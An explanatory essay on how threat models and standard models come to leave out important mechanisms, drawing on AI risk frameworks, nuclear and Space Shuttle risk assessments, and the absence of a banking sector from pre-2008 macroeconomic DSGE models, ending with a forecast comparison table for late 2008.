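# How AI threat models come to leave out a mechanism, and how surprises get them revised

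## What is a threat model, and when does leaving something out matter?

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about. It describes a source of danger, the steps that lead from it to the damage, the conditions each step needs, and the damage itself. Engineers, regulators and security teams write threat models to decide where to look first, because they cannot test or guard against everything. In computer security, the term implies an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids it because some dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) have no clear attacker. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, for similar reasons. Many people who work on AI safety still use the two terms interchangeably, and in this wider sense a threat model covers accidents as well as attacks.

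Suppose an AI model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon. Chin treats that ability as the hazard, the release of the weapon as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. The ability alone harms nobody, and the same knowledge helps medical researchers. For harm to follow, a person with bad intentions has to gain access to the model, get past its refusals, learn something they couldn't have learned before, obtain materials, and finish the work without being stopped. Each condition is also a place to intervene. The developer can check who its customers are or filter the model's answers, and a laboratory supplier can screen orders.

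A mechanism, or channel, is one route by which a cause produces an effect, such as the route from biological knowledge to a released weapon. A field's standard model is the one its members use by default for forecasts, tests or decisions. It nearly always leaves out some of what they collectively know. Economists had studied bank runs for generations before the 2008 crisis, yet their standard models of the whole economy had almost no financial sector. An AI risk framework is a document in which a company, government or standards body states which AI risks it assesses and what follows from the result.

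### What depends on a threat model

Most AI companies' frameworks use if-then rules that link evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do) to safeguards (measures that make harm less likely or less severe). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical rule: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The level of ability named in the "if" is a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each risk it covers. At "High" the company must have safeguards and security controls in place, and at "Critical" it must halt further development until those safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that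 they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

The evaluation in that rule exists because somebody first described the route from a model's knowledge to a weapon. The monitoring team uses the same description to decide what to look for. If nobody has described a route, no evaluation tests for it, so there is no result to trigger a safeguard, however capable the model becomes.

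A threat model written for an AI system that only answers questions has no step at which the system itself acts, so it can easily leave out what an AI agent might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents.

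A capability threshold is also a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that other safety-critical industries state acceptable risk as a likelihood and a severity of harm, whereas AI developers mostly use capability as a proxy for both. This proxy often leaves out circumstances outside the model, such as who is trying to misuse it. "Below the threshold" therefore describes particular abilities, and it supports a conclusion about harm only to the extent that the threat model behind the threshold is right.

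### Five ways for a mechanism to be absent

Sometimes nobody has thought of the mechanism. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the case to illustrate a failure of background theory. Kelvin's calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which physicists had not yet discovered.

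In other cases people know of the mechanism but judge it negligible. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers knew that the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, could fail at low temperatures. Before Columbia was lost in 2003, they also knew that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, attribute the underestimation of these risks largely to overconfidence after earlier successful flights and to poor validation. The models of foam damage, for instance, had not been adequately checked across the full range of flight conditions.

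Analysts may know about a mechanism, and even fear it, but find it too hard to model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the ageing of components and organisational effects as examples. Analysts have no agreed way to represent either in a reactor risk study, and typical studies leave them out.

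A threat model may also leave out a mechanism because a scope rule excludes it. The owner of a nuclear plant may choose to study accidents at full power and leave out those that begin during shutdown. AI frameworks also have scope rules, which is why they give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery than to weapons or cyberattacks. This kind of exclusion is the easiest to find because the document usually states what it covers, but it becomes a problem when someone quotes the result without the scope.

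Finally, a mechanism can be included in a written threat model but neglected in daily practice. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full estimate of the risk from commercial reactors. It concluded that transients (disturbances of normal operation), small losses of coolant and human errors were all important contributors to the risk. In 1978 a review group reported that the regulator's research and rule-making priorities did not adequately reflect this finding (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a transient, led to a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and grew worse because operators misread what was happening. Ziosi and colleagues describe a milder example in AI, where risk standards call for attention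 to foreseeable misuse but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

These causes call for different remedies. More research helps when nobody has imagined the mechanism, but it does little when a published study already describes the mechanism and has gone unread.

### When an omission is dangerous

Every model omits things, and one that didn't would be useless. Drouin and colleagues explain that a reactor study that included every possible starting event and every way a component could fail would be unmanageable. Analysts therefore group events and use one sequence to represent many, usually in a way they expect to overstate the risk a little. Lewis and colleagues thought mathematical completeness was impossible even in principle. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the analysts had left out only small contributions to risk,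 and they called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

Drouin and colleagues count a contributor as significant if considering it could change what the decision-maker does. An analyst can therefore leave avalanches out of a study of a power plant in the desert, and can ignore shutdown accidents when the only question is whether to change a rule that applies at full power. This test suits AI better than a factor of two, since AI companies' frameworks seldom state an overall risk as a number.

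Leaving something out of a threat model is dangerous when the missing part accounts for much of the risk, when it amplifies parts the model does include, or when people rely on the model. It is most dangerous when all three are true.

The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, is an extreme case of a model leaving out something that largely determined the outcome. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model omitted a reaction of lithium-7, a material in the bomb, that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

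Amplification is easier to miss because the omitted event can look minor on its own. For example, a cooling system might have a main pump and a backup pump, each of which fails one time in a thousand. A model that treats these failures as independent would put the chance of both failing together at one in a million, but it would leave out a flood that disables both pumps one time in ten thousand. The flood is ten times rarer than the failure of a single pump, yet it makes the loss of cooling about a hundred times more likely than the model's estimate. The estimate is wrong even though the failure rate for each pump is correct. Lewis and colleagues found the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of such common-cause failures inadequate.

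The people running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had relied on a safety report for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in it. Part of the report's evidence that high-energy collisions do not destroy planets was the Earth's long survival. But observers can only exist on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such destruction were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The omission did no harm, but the people who switched the machine on could not have known that from the report.

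### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. A scientific report that puts a tiny probability on a catastrophe gives that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

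The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose this figure is one in a million, and a reader is 99 per cent confident in the argument but thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The first term is then 0.99 in a million, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, which is about eleven times the report's figure, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

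A one per cent allowance for error may be reasonable. As a benchmark, Ord and colleagues used the rate at which biomedical papers are retracted. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. Biomedical papers are an imperfect stand-in for risk assessments, but they are retracted only for serious flaws that somebody noticed, so the rate of flawed arguments is presumably higher.

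Ord and colleagues concede that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. This makes the formula more useful for exposing an open question than for correcting a number. If P(X | not A) is one in a million, the total is also one in a million, the same as the model's figure. If it is one in ten, the total is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher.

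It also matters mainly for very low estimates. If the model had put the chance at ten per cent, the second term in the example would have added only a thousandth of a percentage point. This helps answer the objection that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower. When the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be at most one in a million lower, but it could be much higher.

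A second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce doubt about a conclusion. This partly answers another objection, that doubt can never end because no argument is certain. Physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments that it would not. Any black holes it created should evaporate. If they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, which a black hole would have to do to be dangerous. If they could lose it, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

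Rechecking the same argument is of limited help in finding a missing mechanism. Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model built from it, and correct calculations. A missing mechanism is a fault in the theory or the model, so checking the calculations will not reveal it.

### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear risk analysts call the uncertainty that omissions create "completeness uncertainty". In their main tool, probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and add them up. Drouin and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in the result. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something the study includes. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk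 that the study leaves out, whether the analysts know about them or not.

The error bars on a published estimate usually leave this last kind out. This is because adding up the listed sequences gives the whole risk only if the list is complete, as *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) explains. Estimates therefore tend to be too low, and in a new system the known causes can account for a small fraction of the total risk.

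Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall. Using a later risk model that included the lessons of both Shuttle accidents, they estimated that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study at the time would have found. For reactors, they compared the Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the world's record to the end of 2012. There had been three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the rate was ten times the prediction. A ratio based on three accidents is uncertain, and the study described American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Still, the risk estimates in both industries were too low, by well over the factor of two that Lewis and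 colleagues called significant.

An analyst's options for dealing with completeness uncertainty depend on whether the gap is known. For a known gap, Drouin and colleagues recommend a bounding analysis, which means assuming the worst plausible contribution from the missing part and seeing whether the decision changes. For unknown gaps, they rely on safety margins, monitoring and correction, because nobody can bound a mechanism that hasn't been identified. Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting from the record of similar machines. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a study that gives a new rocket far better odds has probably missed something. AI developers have no comparable record. Even where a record exists, organisations have been slow to use it. Benjamin and colleagues note that space programmes routinely required reserves for cost, schedule and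 mass, but none for the calculated probability of losing the crew.

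## What was missing from macroeconomic models before 2008?

By 2007 academic macroeconomists had largely settled on one kind of model of the economy, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, and many central banks had recently begun using it to make forecasts and compare policies. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explained the name in the bank's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010). "Dynamic" means households and firms look ahead when they decide what to do. "Stochastic" means random shocks hit the economy, such as a change in the pace of technical progress. "General" means the model covers the whole economy, and "equilibrium" means everyone in it pursues stated goals within stated limits.

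A much-cited example is the model of the American economy in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), by Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Rafael Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium. The model has 14 equations for 14 variables and is driven by seven kinds of random shock. Smets and Wouters fitted it to quarterly figures from 1966 to 2004 for output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, prices and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) controls.

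### Three relations

Three of the equations do most of the work. In each of them the variables are deviations from the economy's long-run path. The first links spending to the interest rate. Without a term for hours worked, it reads:

consumption = a × last quarter's consumption + (1 − a) × expected consumption next quarter − c × (interest rate − expected inflation + b)

In the model, people change their spending slowly, and they spend more now if they expect to be better off later. They spend less when the interest rate is high compared with expected inflation, because saving then earns more. The term b is a random disturbance that contains most of the model's treatment of finance.

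The second relation links inflation to slack, meaning unused workers and machines. Smets and Wouters estimate that firms change their prices only about every three quarters. When demand is strong, costs rise and squeeze profit margins, so firms that get the chance to reset their prices raise them. When there is slack, costs and inflation fall. Inflation also depends on past and expected inflation.

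The third is the central bank's rule. With Smets and Wouters' average estimates filled in, it is:

interest rate = 0.81 × last quarter's rate + 0.19 × (2.0 × inflation + 0.08 × output gap) + 0.22 × change in the output gap + a random shock

The output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if prices and wages were fully flexible. The central bank moves its interest rate about a fifth of the way to its target level each quarter. If inflation stays one percentage point higher, the bank eventually raises its rate by about two percentage points.

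Together, these relations make the economy correct itself. If households suddenly cut spending, slack appears and inflation drops, so the central bank lowers its interest rate and spending recovers.

The model also forecast well. Smets and Wouters tested it on the years 1990 to 2004 against statistical models that only extrapolate from past patterns. It matched the best of them one quarter ahead and clearly beat them at horizons of up to three years. The United States had just two small recessions between 1982 and 2007, so this was a fair test of ordinary conditions, but it could not have exposed a gap that mattered only in a financial collapse.

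### What the equations left out

The model has no banks. Households own the economy's machines and buildings and rent them to firms, so savings become investment without passing through an intermediary that could fail. Nobody defaults, and nobody has debts that could grow too large for their net worth. The model does contain an asset price, the value of installed capital, and investment drops when that price falls, but the fall ruins nobody because nobody has borrowed against the asset.

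The model also explains only one interest rate, which Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, describes as the rate on a safe one-period bond. It therefore cannot explain why borrowing was getting more expensive for many companies in the autumn of 2008 while the Fed was cutting its rate.

Smets and Wouters define the disturbance b as a gap, whatever its cause, between the rate the central bank controls and the return on the assets that households hold. They noted that a rise in b has similar effects to a loss of borrowers' wealth in earlier models that did include credit problems, so they knew it was standing in for such problems. But b is random, and neither heavy borrowing nor falling asset prices makes a large value more likely. They also estimated that it fades quickly, with about 22 per cent of a disturbance left after one quarter and 5 per cent after two. The model can therefore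 represent a brief burst of financial stress, but a credit squeeze that lasted a year would require several separate random disturbances.

William Dudley, president of the New York Fed for nine years from 2009, said in an interview on 1 June 2018 that "the big DSGE model" "didn't include a finance sector" (Liberty Street Economics, *Hey, Economist! Outgoing New York Fed President Bill Dudley on FOMC Preparation*, 2018). The remark has been reported as being about the Fed's model, but Dudley didn't say whose model he meant. The major models that some economists used for forecasting therefore couldn't produce a financial collapse that brought down the rest of the economy. Dudley had made a similar complaint in January 2014, when he told the American Economic Association that well-developed models with a realistic financial sector still didn't exist, according to ForexLive (2014).

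In the same interview, Dudley said he had argued for about twenty years, first at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, that the Fed's rate affects the economy through broader financial conditions, and that the link between the rate and those conditions varies a good deal. This view avoided part of the problem, so at least one senior official had a working account of what the single interest rate left out.

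### From a loss to a recession

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans and securities, and owes 96 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 4 is its capital, which belongs to its owners. Leverage is assets divided by capital, so this bank has leverage of 25. If some borrowers fail to repay and the bank loses 1, its assets fall to 99 and its capital to 3. Its leverage rises to 33, although it has not borrowed anything more.

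Suppose the bank's lenders or regulators won't accept leverage above 25. With capital of 3 it can hold assets of only 75, so a loss of 1 forces it to sell 24 and use the money to repay debt. A bank that started with capital of 10 and wanted to stay at leverage of 10 would have to sell only 9. The first bank could avoid selling anything by raising new capital of 0.96, because capital of 3.96 is enough to support assets of 99. But investors are reluctant to put money into a bank when they cannot tell how much more it will lose.

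A sale by one bank may hardly move prices, but if many banks hold similar assets and all have to sell, prices fall and everyone who still owns those assets takes a further loss. If the bank's remaining 75 of assets loses 1 per cent of its value, its capital drops from 3 to 2.25. It can then hold only about 56 of assets, over two-fifths less than before the two losses of 1 per cent.

The bank's own lenders may not wait for this to happen. At the earlier point, where it has assets of 99 and debts of 96, the bank can repay everybody if it has time. But if all its lenders ask for their money today, it has to sell everything at once, and at a discount of 5 per cent it raises only 94. Lenders at the back of the queue will lose money, so each has a reason to get to the front. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of such runs in 1983. *Financial Frictions in Macroeconomic Models* (Duncan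 and Nolan, 2017) summarises the model as showing that the bank can be solvent if nobody runs and insolvent if they do.

A shrinking bank stops renewing loans. Large companies can sometimes sell bonds to investors instead, but small firms and households rarely can, so they cut back on investment, hiring and spending. Output falls, more borrowers miss their payments, and the banks lose more money.

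The historical record suggests that whether lenders' losses lead to a recession depends on whether there is a banking crisis. Duncan and Nolan describe work by Giesecke and colleagues on American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2010, including the 1870s, when more than half of all outstanding bonds defaulted. Waves of bond defaults had no significant or systematic effect on output, whereas banking crises did. Part of the reason may be that bank lending grew soon after a wave of bond defaults, so companies could borrow from banks instead, but the bond market did not grow in the same way after a banking crisis.

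### What a model without this channel could predict

The losses began in housing, a subject that had been presented to policymakers before the worst of the crisis. On 1 September 2007 Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the Fed, spoke at the central bankers' annual conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. *Housing and the monetary transmission mechanism* (Mishkin, 2007) emphasizes housing as one of the routes by which interest rates affect the economy, which policymakers have to understand to set rates well.

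In a model where lenders have no balance sheets, falling house prices reduce output mainly because homeowners feel poorer and builders build less. Suppose, for illustration, that homes are worth one and a half times annual output, and that owners cut their spending by 4 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lose. A 20 per cent fall in house prices then destroys wealth equal to 30 per cent of annual output, and homeowners' spending drops by 1.2 per cent of output. The central bank then lowers its interest rate, which reverses part of the drop.

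In the year to June 2009, American output per person fell by roughly 4 per cent, according to the Minneapolis Fed essay, even though the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero. This is not strictly comparable with the invented figure, which leaves out construction, and the recession had causes besides housing. Still, the wealth effect alone explains much less than the actual fall, and replacing the 4 cents with another plausible value would not add a bank run to the model.

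The losses were also less evenly spread than in a model with perfect financial markets, where people can insure against every risk, so a 4 per cent fall costs everyone about two weeks' pay. In the actual recession, most people kept their jobs, but some lost half their income or more. Kocherlakota thought this risk of a very large personal loss made recessions so troubling, so he came to put more weight on unemployment benefits and less on growth figures.

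Including a banking sector in the model might not have produced a warning. Whelan doubts that simple models of this type, whose equations are all linear approximations, could capture a rare and violent event. Whelan adds that every major central bank had a department watching banks and financial markets, and those departments missed the danger too.

### The financial accelerator

Economists had already put part of the missing channel into a DSGE model. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist (1999), in *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework*, did so nearly a decade before the crisis, and Ben Bernanke was chairman of the Fed when it came. Their starting point is that a lender can't see how a firm's project has turned out without paying to check. The more of its own money the firm has at stake, the less the lender has to fear, and the cheaper the loan. The extra cost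 of borrowing, compared with using one's own funds, therefore depends on a ratio:

extra cost of borrowing = f(net worth ÷ assets), where f rises as the ratio falls

A firm with machines and buildings worth 100 and debts of 50 has a net worth of 50, half of its assets. If the price of machines and buildings falls by 10 per cent, its assets are worth 90 and its net worth is 40, or 44 per cent of assets. Lenders then charge the firm more, and it invests less. When many firms invest less, demand for machines and buildings drops, which lowers their price and the firms' net worth again. Bernanke and colleagues called this a financial accelerator because credit markets "amplify and propagate shocks" that began elsewhere.

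Duncan and Nolan contrast this with an economy in which borrowing is frictionless. There, a lower asset price helps end a downturn because it raises buyers' expected return and so attracts investment. With the accelerator, the lower price also reduces the value of the collateral that firms need to borrow, so it can make the downturn worse.

Other models included parts of what happened in 2008. In a 1997 model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore, lenders refuse to lend more than the collateral is worth, so a fall in its price cuts credit directly. In 2005 Matteo Iacoviello tied borrowing to the value of housing. In *Shocks, Structures or Monetary Policies?* (October 2007), Christiano, Motto and Rostagno used an estimated model with financial frictions to compare the Fed with the European Central Bank. But these models were exceptions. The economist Noah Smith, in *Is macro doomed to always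 fight the last war?* (Noahpinion, 2014), recalls very little finance in mainstream models before 2009, and names the work of Bernanke and co-authors as the biggest exception.

One reason is that many researchers had considered the mechanism and judged it small. Bernanke and colleagues had found a significant effect on the business cycle under reasonable assumptions. But according to Duncan and Nolan, later researchers found that the friction made investment more volatile without changing the total stock of capital much. Employment in the models then varied too little to match American data, and a consensus formed that these frictions were not substantial. There was also a theoretical objection. Everyone can see a recession, so borrowers and lenders could write contracts that adjust repayments when one arrives, which would remove most of the amplification. Arvind Krishnamurthy made a similar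 argument about Kiyotaki and Moore's model in 2003. The accelerator therefore depends on people using simpler contracts than they could, though in practice most loans do have fixed repayments.

Research from 2009 gave finance a larger role by letting the financial friction itself vary at random. Nolan and Thoenissen found that these shocks were closely linked to the start of recessions and accounted for much of the variation in output. The models fitted the data better, but they had gone back to treating financial trouble as coming from outside the model.

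Financial accelerator models still lacked a bank that could get into trouble. The borrowers in these models were firms and, in Iacoviello's case, households. Individual firms do go bankrupt in the model of Bernanke and colleagues, so Duncan and Nolan's claim that default was also missing is too strong for that model. But the lender there spreads its money over many firms and charges enough to cover the expected failures, so defaults never reduce its capital. It cannot be forced to sell assets, and its depositors have no reason to run.

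That limits what the finding of a small effect could show. A 1 per cent fall in asset values costs a firm with leverage of 2 only 2 per cent of its net worth, but it costs a bank with leverage of 25 a full 25 per cent. The models behind the consensus did not include banks with such high leverage.

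## Which modelling methods kept finance out?

When the crisis began in 2007, economists had had Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs for 24 years and the financial accelerator for eight, but the model that several central banks relied on included neither. Much of the reason was how macroeconomists solved their models, what data they used, and how they judged a model's quality.

### Straight lines

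People in a DSGE model base their decisions on what they expect, but what they can expect depends partly on what everyone decides today. Economists worked out how to solve models with this loop in the 1970s, but their techniques suited only linear models, in which a shock twice as big has twice the effect. Olivier Blanchard, then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, recalled in *Where Danger Lurks* (2014) that other models were "difficult, if not impossible, to solve". Modellers therefore replaced each curved relation with a straight line that approximated it near the economy's normal state.

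Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 6, and its lenders won't accept leverage above 25. It can lose 2 without having to sell anything, but a loss of 3 forces it to sell assets worth 22, and a loss of 4 forces it to sell assets worth 46. Because small losses near the normal state don't cause any sales, a straight line drawn there predicts no forced sales after a loss of any size.

Blanchard's main point is that the technique changed what economists believed. They came to think of the economy itself as roughly linear and self-correcting, and kept thinking this even after they learned to solve other kinds of model. Some economists disagreed, among them Frank Hahn of Cambridge, who told Blanchard that linear models, including Blanchard's own, were "Mickey Mouse" models. Macroeconomics courses routinely covered bank runs, but teachers often presented them as a problem that deposit insurance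 had largely solved. The runs in 2008, however, were mainly on investment banks and other firms that deposit insurance did not cover.

Kocherlakota's Minneapolis Fed essay gives an earlier example of a technique shaping a conclusion. In the 1980s, most researchers could solve only models whose outcome was already the best for society. In such models, any government attempt to stabilise the economy does harm. The essay describes the link between the technique and this conclusion as almost coincidental, but economists spent much of the decade arguing over the conclusion as a finding about policy.

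Linearity explains only part of the omission, because economists also used linear approximations to solve the financial accelerator models, which included finance. A linear approximation can represent a loan that gets more expensive as the borrower's net worth falls, but not a limit that takes effect only after a certain loss, or a run that happens only if depositors expect one.

### Calm data

If a constraint binds in 2 per cent of years, and each year is independent, the chance that it never binds in a 24-year sample is 0.98^24, or about 62 per cent. A modeller would need about 150 years of data for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it bind at least once. If the years when it binds come in clusters, a sample with none of them is even more likely.

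From 1984 to 2007, a period economists call the Great Moderation, output in most rich countries varied unusually little. In *Have We Underestimated the Likelihood and Severity of Zero Lower Bound Events?*, Chung, Laforte and colleagues (2011) measured how relying on data from this period affected the Fed's models. They studied the risk that interest rates would hit their lower limit. A central bank cannot cut its rate much below zero, because people would then hold cash instead of bonds. This limit is a different omission from the banking channel, but it has the same statistical problem. When Chung and colleagues based the size of shocks on 1984 to 2007 alone, three models based on economic theory gave very low odds that the Fed's rate would reach zero within five years, and trivial odds that it would stay there for a year. By the time they wrote, it had been there for two years.

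Even when estimated on data going back to 1968 and ending in 2007, a slightly modified version of Smets and Wouters' model gave a less than 1 per cent chance that interest rates would spend a full year at zero at some point before the end of 2012. Adding data up to the middle of 2010, which included the crisis, raised the figure only to 1 per cent. The extra data made the estimated shocks larger, but the model still had no mechanism to make a slump last.

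Modellers would have needed data from several countries to see the risk of a financial crisis. Even going further back in American data would not have been enough. Chung and colleagues cite a review of many countries that found crises in roughly 4 to 5 per cent of years, typically followed by a large and lasting loss of output. They also note that the United States had no such event between the Second World War and 2007. At the rate the review found, any one country would have about a one-in-three chance of going 24 years without a crisis.

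### Shocks that stood in for finance

A model's variables respond to one another, so it needs a shock from outside to set them moving. Kocherlakota called the usual shocks "patently unrealistic". Many models relied on large quarterly swings in technology, while others assumed that everyone suddenly became less willing to work or that machines wore out faster. He asked what could have caused a widespread loss of technological efficiency in the 1930s, and thought that economists used such shocks only as a convenient way to make their models vary as much as the real economy does.

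The shocks also made the models fit the data. Earlier DSGE models had seven or eight variables but only one or two shocks, so the variables moved together much more closely than they do in reality, which made policymakers distrust the models. Smets and Wouters' 2007 model has seven shocks for seven data series, and with as many shocks as series, a modeller can nearly always find a sequence of shocks that reproduces the history exactly. Statistical tests of fit then depend largely on how big the shocks have to be, and small shocks are enough in calm years.

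This method accounts for the financial crisis and recession of 2008 and 2009 without modelling any banks. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) used a version of Smets and Wouters' model to estimate how much each shock contributed to the fall in output. Most of the fall came from b, the unexplained gap between the central bank's rate and the return on other assets, and from a drop in how efficiently savings turn into new capital. They interpreted both shocks as stand-ins for trouble in financial markets.

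In the same calculation, unexpectedly tight Fed policy also made the recession worse. The model's linear rule implied an interest rate below zero, but the actual rate stopped at about 0.25 per cent. The model could account for the difference only as a random shock to the central bank's decisions, so the lower limit on interest rates appears in the results as a choice by the Fed.

The main shocks also differed from model to model. In the Fed's large forecasting model, FRB/US, shocks to the demand for new houses and to the value of homes accounted for about half of the shortfall in output. In the Fed's DSGE model, the main cause was a jump in the extra return that investors demand for taking risk, which by early 2009 was three standard deviations from its average. Neither model explains why its shock arrived when it did. Kocherlakota thought economists put too much weight on fit in any case,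 because policymakers mostly want to know what a new policy would do, and a model built to match past data in every detail is likely to be worse at predicting that.

### When financing doesn't matter

In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, the value of a firm does not depend on how much of its money is borrowed. Suppose a firm with no debt is worth 100. It borrows 50 and pays the cash to its shareholders. The lenders now have a claim worth 50 and the shares are worth the other 50. Someone who bought all the debt and shares would receive the same income the firm produced before, so the total is still 100. The proof assumes that there are no taxes or bankruptcy costs, and that everyone has the same information and can borrow on the same terms.

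In that world an economist can safely ignore balance sheets, so leaving them out looks like applying a theorem. Standard macroeconomic models made the even stronger assumption that households and firms could borrow against all their future income and insure against every risk, which Kocherlakota called "clearly unrealistic".

There is little evidence that the theorem kept finance out, though it probably helped make the omission respectable. Kocherlakota gives two other reasons why macroeconomists left out the details of financial markets. These details seemed irrelevant to American recessions since the Second World War, and they were hard to model because most theories of trading and corporate finance depend on some people knowing things that others don't.

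### The price of an addition

In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out a flaw in the large economic models that governments then used. Their equations described past behaviour, such as how much firms invested at a given interest rate. But if the central bank changed its policy, firms would change their expectations, and the old relation would no longer hold. Lucas's followers concluded that a model had to start from things that policy does not change, mainly what people want and what firms can produce. Economists call these microfoundations.

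This made each new part hard to add. To include imperfect insurance, for example, a modeller has to account for people running down their savings when they lose their jobs. Workers with different histories then have different wealth, and the model has to track how wealth is distributed and how that distribution in turn affects the whole economy. Economists therefore tended to add one friction at a time. According to Kocherlakota, models with slow-moving prices usually had no financial frictions, models with financial frictions had no slow-moving prices, and neither had a realistic labour market. A bank crisis that puts people out of work involves at least financial frictions and the labour market.

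Research on crises continued elsewhere in macroeconomics. Caballero (2010), in *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, divides the field into a core, which built DSGE models of the whole economy, and a periphery, which studied one mechanism at a time. Before 2008 the periphery had produced work on bubbles, fire sales, runs and the spirals that start when collateral loses value. In Caballero's own department, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, crises are one of the four parts of the first-year doctoral course in macroeconomics. But the periphery's work was mostly qualitative. Economists could use it to explain how a fire sale spreads, but not to give central banks the numbers they wanted, such as how much output would fall next year.

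Many economists expected the core to absorb these mechanisms gradually. Caballero doubted that it could, because some of them conflict with the core's assumption of rational expectations. Under this assumption, people make the best possible forecasts from the information they have, which in practice means they know the statistics of the whole economy. In a model that Caballero built with Alp Simsek, a bank normally checks only the firms it trades with. When some banks get into trouble, it also has to find out about its partners' partners, and then about theirs. Eventually this takes too much effort, and the bank protects itself by cutting its lending. The panic happens because banks do not understand the whole system, so assuming that they do rules out the panic.

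Caballero also criticises how economists judged the core's models. The models matched some quantities, such as output, but did much worse on prices. Economists labelled the failures "puzzles" and set them aside. They sometimes dismissed a mechanism as irrelevant because it had little effect in a core model, when the model's artificial restrictions had suppressed that effect. They may have made this mistake when they concluded that the financial accelerator was small.

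### A test on the 2008 recession

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested how the omission affected forecasts by comparing two versions of Smets and Wouters' model. One had no financial frictions. The other included the financial accelerator and also used data on the credit spread, the gap between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. The spread widens when investors worry about default. For each forecast, they used only the data available at the time.

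In October 2007 both versions predicted a slowdown, and their forecasts were more pessimistic than the average professional forecast. Neither assigned any significant probability to a collapse. In July 2008 the version without frictions predicted a weak year and then a rebound, much as the professionals did. The version with frictions predicted no strong rebound and assigned substantial probability to a sharp fall. The actual figure for the last quarter of 2008 was just outside its 90 per cent range.

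The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. By 10 January 2009 official output figures were available only up to the end of September, so forecasters still had to estimate the quarter that had just ended:

| Forecast made on 10 January 2009 | Output growth, last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Model without financial frictions | +0.5% |
| Model with financial frictions | 0% |
| Same model, with that quarter's credit spread and Fed interest rate | about −1.3% |
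| Average professional forecaster | about −1.3% |
| Actual | −1.7% |

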